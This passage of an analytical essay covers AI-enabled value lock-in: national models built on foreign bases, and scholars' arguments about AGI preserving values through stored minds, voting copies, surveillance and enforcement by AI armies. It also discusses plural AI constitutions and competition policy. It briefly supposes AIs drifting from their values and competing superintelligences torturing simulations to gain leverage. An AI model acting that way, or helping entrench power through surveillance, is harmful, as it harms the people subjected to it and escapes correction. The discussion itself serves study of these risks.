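The Polish and Greek models are both descended from Llama, an American model. Both have probably inherited any falsehood Llama learned in pretraining, so comparing them is unlikely to expose it. Further training can change a model's political answers, but Perplexity's attempt to remove the Chinese slant from R1 worked much better in English than in Chinese. A national developer that tests its model only in its own language could miss a slant that remains in other languages.

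Some countries do train models from scratch, as Swiss public universities did with Apertus in 2025 and European developers did with EuroLLM. Foreign influence can still enter later, as it may have in Amália, a Portuguese model built on EuroLLM using safety data generated by DeepSeek.

A country that builds on foreign models still has some freedom if it can choose between more than one. Singapore's national AI programme has published versions of SEA-LION based on Google's Gemma and others based on Alibaba's Qwen, so it could drop either supplier and continue with the other. If both stopped publishing their weights, Singapore would have to keep building on ageing models or train a large model itself. For the latter, it may need an American licence to import the chips under the November rule.

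## Arguments about the long run: many actors, each with fixed values

Values could narrow for centuries even if rival chatbots stay available for decades, because anyone able to fix a society's values would rely much more on armies, police and laws than on chatbots. Researchers disagree about whether a world with several such actors would be safer than a world with one.

### How AGI could preserve a set of values

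Past rulers who tried to fix their society's values failed because they died, their supporters turned on them or foreigners intervened. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich", for example, lasted 12 years. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that AGI could feasibly remove these obstacles, but they say little about how likely this is. To lock in its values, an institution would have to store them, keep its AIs faithful to them and suppress its rivals.

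Later generations with a written constitution have to guess what its drafters would have thought about new problems. An institution with AGI could instead store a whole mind, such as an AI that had spent years discussing difficult cases with the founders. Error-correcting codes keep digital data intact, and copies in many places would survive any local disaster. But storage helps only if someone can first give an AI the intended values, which is the unsolved alignment problem. Finnveden and his co-authors think solving a relatively simple version of the problem would be enough here, because the AI would only need to match humans and an institution without competitors could use slow, expensive methods to check it.

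An AI that keeps learning may drift away from its original values, so whenever an important new question came up, the institution could start a fresh copy of the original AI and tell it only what it needed to know. MacAskill compares this to conjuring up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to ask them what the US Constitution means. This works only if the original AI can understand a changed world from a briefing, and if the briefing doesn't change its values. An institution that feared such a change could forbid certain philosophical questions or even halt technological progress.

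The institution could also have several copies with slightly different backgrounds judge each question and take a majority vote. If each copy has a 1 percent chance of having drifted, independently of the others, the chance that most of three have drifted is 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 0.03 percent. With five copies it is about 0.001 percent. This applies Condorcet's theorem to loyalty to the founders instead of truth, and it also depends on the votes being independent. Copies of one mind are far from independent, so an argument that converts one may convert them all. Finnveden and his co-authors propose voting only as a remedy for random drift. For drift that affects every copy, they suggest supervision by less-informed copies and keeping the AIs away from whatever causes the drift.

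To suppress rivals, the institution would have to stop anyone else from building weapons of mass destruction, creating a comparable power or settling space beyond its reach. In the extreme case, one AI would watch each person. The researchers estimated in 2022 that chips with roughly the computing power of a human brain cost $10 an hour to rent. At that price, watching eight billion people around the clock would cost about $700 trillion a year, roughly seven times the world's output. But they cite estimates that the price of computation has fallen 6- to 300-fold per decade. At the slower rate, the annual cost would fall to about $19 trillion after twenty years, and at the faster rate to $2.3 trillion after ten. They think much less surveillance would probably be enough.

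This last part of the argument starts from a "dominant institution" that already has uncontested military and economic power. In *Liberalism Forever*, a defence of markets and democracy for the far future, Goldstein and Salib (2026) object that no such institution has ever existed. They consider lock-in more a question of institutions than of technology. Elections, separated powers and individual rights exist to stop any group from taking control permanently. Goldstein and Salib see no reason why people in a plural society would agree to give up these protections.

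### Several lock-ins at once

A country could use the same methods at home without dominating the world. MacAskill argues that its values would last if it kept a stable share of world power. Countries' shares could stay stable if defending territory became much easier than attacking it. New weapons eventually overcame castles and trenches, but no new weapons would appear once people had invented everything important. Settlements around distant stars might be especially easy to defend.

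Two governments could also agree on a treaty, train an AGI to understand and enforce it, and build every military and police robot in both countries to obey it. Both might accept such a treaty to avoid a war, but each would need to inspect the other's AIs well enough to confirm their goals, which nobody can do reliably today. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman similarly suggest that groups with different values could design an AI that pursues a compromise between them and give it the military power to enforce the deal.

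Goldstein and Salib reply that contracts, elections and legislation already offer commitments of many strengths and lengths, and that it is unclear why anyone would prefer a commitment this strong and this long. MacAskill partly anticipates this, writing that the treaties both sides want would not necessarily last indefinitely. But a government might still prefer a permanent treaty if it expected to be the weaker party when a temporary one expired.

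If three blocs fixed their values in this way, the world could meet the definition of global value lock-in even though the blocs disagreed with one another. The chatbot market might look healthy throughout, because a citizen could compare the three blocs' models and find real disagreement, although no government would ever change its values.

A bloc's leaders could hold power for a thousand years without planning that far ahead at the start. MacAskill describes a process he calls "lock-in escape velocity", in which leaders who are secure for 10 years use that time to secure another 20, then another 40, and so on. Seven such stages, including the first 10 years, cover 1,270 years. If each stage has a 90 percent chance of success, the chance of completing all seven is 0.9⁷, or 48 percent. A government that had to renew its hold on power every ten years at the same odds would have a 0.003 percent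 chance of lasting a thousand years.

If three blocs attempt this independently, each with the same invented 48 percent chance of success, the chance that all three succeed is 0.48³, or 11 percent, but the chance that at least one does is 86 percent. Having more blocs makes it less likely that the whole world gets locked in and more likely that some part of it does. Treaties would weaken the first effect because the blocs' outcomes would no longer be independent.

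MacAskill gives some reasons to prefer several fixed powers to one. People who seize control of the world are unusually likely to be sadistic or psychopathic, and under a single dictator, groups with different moral views lose the chance to trade with one another.

### What rivals make harder

Rivals have often forced societies to change. Japan had almost completely suppressed the use of guns until an American fleet arrived in 1853, and the government then rearmed. In *Weak point in "most important century"*, Karnofsky considers competition between societies the source of change that technology is least likely to remove. Advanced AI might end ageing, natural disasters and the turnover of generations, but governments could still attack each other. But he describes three ways military competition could end. One country could gain an overwhelming lead in technology, the major powers could agree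 to divide up the galaxy, or defence could become easy.

Competition also makes some ways of preserving values too risky. A dominant institution can spend years checking its AIs, or halt technological progress to keep them from drifting. A country with ambitious neighbours can do neither safely, because a rival that skips the checks may overtake it. This pressure would disappear if defence were easy and treaties were enforceable, which is why MacAskill's argument depends heavily on both.

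Goldstein and Salib extend the point to ideas. A visionary who retreats to the desert avoids unwelcome truths but may die without followers, whereas one who preaches to strangers risks being persuaded by them. They argue that competition tends towards moral progress if isolation harms those who choose it and open exchange favours truth over ideas that merely spread well. Both conditions are doubtful for a bloc with AGI. Such a bloc could do its own research and manufacturing, so isolation might do it little harm. In the persuasion experiments, false claims persuaded people about as well as true ones, which gives some reason to doubt that open exchange favours truth.

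People can also leave a society that fails them, as millions did in East Germany before its government built the Berlin Wall in 1961. The threat of departure restrains rulers only if another country will accept the people who leave and their own government cannot stop them. AI surveillance would make stopping them easier. Losing workers would also matter less to a government whose AIs do most of the work.

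Separate AI systems can keep one mistake from spreading everywhere. *The Future of AI is Many, Not One* (2026) argues that AI communities should work like scientific ones, with models that differ in design, training data and ways of reasoning. Its example is the Wright brothers, who belonged to a community where most people were trying other approaches. It recommends a mixture of models because a group of only contrarians would give too little weight to accuracy. In *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer*, Naam (2026) makes a political version of the argument, that concentrated power is the greatest risk and wide access to AI protects against it.

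The protection is weaker if the systems have a common origin, as the Polish and Greek models built on Llama do. If several countries used one base model for the AIs that enforce their laws, a flaw in that model could affect all their institutions, however different the laws were.

### Many constitutions in one company

A single company could supply variety by giving its models different constitutions, which are documents that state the values it wants a model to have. Anthropic has written one for Claude (Abiri, *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, 2026). *A Thousand AI Constitutions* (2026) argues that each leading laboratory should build many kinds of AI on many sets of values, because this would reduce risk, make AI more politically legitimate, create value that emerges from the combination, and avoid value lock-in.

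There is some evidence that a laboratory could do this. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) compares a model trained on principles gathered from the public with one trained on a developer's own principles. The first model showed less bias on nine social dimensions and performed as well at language and mathematics. The two models also seemed to differ in ways that reflected their principles. This fits Bladon and Bent's finding that post-training can make models very different from each other.

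A set of models deliberately chosen for variety may also cover more values than the market does. Mitic, Sedahmed and colleagues (2026), in *The Constitutional Coverage Trilemma in AI Governance*, tested how 23 leading models rank safety, helpfulness, honesty, autonomy and equity when these conflict. They asked 1,649 Americans to make the same trade-offs. Each value had supporters, and no group made up as much as a third of the participants. The researchers measured "regret", how far the available models fell short of what people wanted. A pair of hypothetical models, one devoted to honesty and the other to autonomy, produced 47 percent less average regret than the full set of 23 real ones.

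However, regret falls when each person gets a model that suits them, so a market could score perfectly even if nobody encountered anyone else's values. The measure therefore suits the goal of preserving many outlooks better than the goal of triangulation.

Variety within a company and variety between countries fail in different circumstances:

| | Many constitutions in one company | Models from several countries |
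|---|---|---|
| Who decides how they differ | The company | Many companies and governments, without a common plan |
| What they probably share | Pretraining data, staff and owner | Much web text and some of one another's outputs |
| What could end the variety | A decision by one board or one government | Bans, chip shortages or the failure of several developers |

A thousand models from one company could represent outlooks that no government sponsors, including those of minorities in every country. But they would probably share the errors of a common base model, and the company could withdraw them all at once. Models from different countries are harder to remove together, but their answers to moral surveys are so similar that they may add little diversity on questions about family or personal conduct.

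Political pressure on AI constitutions is already growing in the United States. According to an August 2026 Lawfare article, these documents contain speech protected by the First Amendment, which would limit the government's power to dictate them. If courts agree, American companies will have more freedom to offer many constitutions, but one country's courts would still decide the limits of that freedom.

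A company would probably also want some rules in every constitution. *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* interprets the safety that Anthropic asks of Claude as "successfully kicking the can down the road to maintain pluralism". If every model had to follow a safety rule like this, the company would be fixing one value to keep the others open.

### Competition and the power to restrain it

MacAskill accepts this kind of trade-off for whole societies. In what he calls the "lock-in paradox", people may need to lock in some institutions and ideas to prevent a more complete lock-in. The economist Robin Hanson's *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022) quotes several of MacAskill's proposals, including international rules that would stop any country from becoming too populous, much as antitrust law stops a company from dominating a market. MacAskill also favours a "long reflection", a safe period,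 perhaps of centuries, in which humanity would work out what a good future is before doing anything irreversible.

He supports such limits partly because competition can select values that nobody chose. Without limits, he expects the ideologies that produce the most military power to suppress the others. Karnofsky describes a similar future in which digital beings compete for resources across the galaxy. The most ambitious, hard-working and aggressive would spread furthest, and might do little except strive for more. Many independent actors could bring about this outcome even if none of them wanted it.

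Hanson replies that MacAskill confuses two routes to fixed values. In one, an immortal power takes over the world and freezes its own values. In the other, competition gradually favours the fittest values. Hanson doubts that immortality would keep values stable, since firms, clubs and cities can outlive their members and still change their values. But these organisations have nothing like the resets and error correction that Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe, so they are weak evidence about institutions with those safeguards.

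Hanson's main objection is that a central power strong enough to restrain competition could itself take over. He concedes that competition may make values converge in the long run, but guesses that they would converge much faster under such a power. Goldstein and Salib have a related worry about the long reflection. At 3 percent growth a year, an economy becomes more than 360 times larger in 200 years, so a society that wanted to finish reflecting before such radical change would have to stop even modest growth. They doubt that a liberal society could do this and remain liberal.

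The objection is strong against a world authority but much weaker against ordinary competition policy. A national regulator that stops one AI company from buying its rivals needs no power over other countries and no view about which values are best. It could still abuse its position, for example by approving only mergers between companies that flatter the government, but voters and courts could correct that as long as they kept their own power.

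Rivalry between blocs may also end with one bloc in control. MacAskill expects AI to speed up its own development so much that even a small lead could become decisive. Governments that believe this have a reason to race and to skip safety checks that would slow them. *Here Are The Pathways*, by a founder of Formation Research, includes among its routes to lock-in a great-power conflict that leaves one state in control. A commenter on the post adds that spreading power among several AIs could be catastrophic in another way, because competing superintelligences might torture simulations of one another's principals to gain leverage.

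Even a peaceful world with many actors might eventually lock in its values. Karnofsky points out that a society without lock-in keeps getting new chances to choose it, and a few years under leaders who want it could make it permanent. If the chance of that choice were 1 percent per century, the chance of it happening at least once in 10,000 years would be about 63 percent. Karnofsky thinks a future of "true dynamism" is possible but might require deliberate measures to enforce diversity, which again raises Hanson's worry about who would enforce it.

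### From chatbot users to people in power

Most of these arguments concern governments or AIs with armies, so a consumer's choice of chatbot matters to them only if it somehow affects the values of powerful actors. Each argument needs a different link:

| Argument | Link from chatbots to power | What would break the link |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals expose failures | People read a foreign model's answers and put pressure on their leaders | Leaders no longer need people's support |
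| People can leave | Lost customers or citizens make a company or government change course | AIs replace the income and labour that people provided |
| Separate systems limit errors | The AIs that governments rely on are as varied as those the public uses | Officials all adopt one model, or several built on the same base |
| Many constitutions keep values open | The variety sold to consumers carries over to AIs with real authority | A government orders one constitution for official use |
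| Competition selects values | Commercial success decides which company's AIs gain power | Governments choose AIs for loyalty or security |
| Restraining competition is dangerous | Rules for the chatbot market give a regulator power over much more | Courts and elections keep the regulator's role narrow |

The argument that countries could each lock in their own values doesn't depend on such a link, because a government could lock in its values whichever chatbots its citizens used. A market of models from different countries might slow this down, but the market's existence is not evidence that it won't happen.

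Public pressure is the most plausible of these links at present. Chatbots can change people's opinions, and governments still depend on voters, soldiers, officials and taxpayers. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman observe that many coups and revolutions succeeded because essential supporters joined them or let them happen. AGI would remove that check if it could do the supporters' work. A foreign model might persuade a general to disobey an order, but that would make no difference if the army were made up of machines that could not be persuaded.

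Having a choice of chatbots could therefore affect lock-in mainly before governments hand such work to AI, while people can still refuse to build institutions that would no longer need their consent. If MacAskill is right about escape velocity, this period could end well before permanent lock-in is technically possible, because leaders would at first need to secure only the next ten years.
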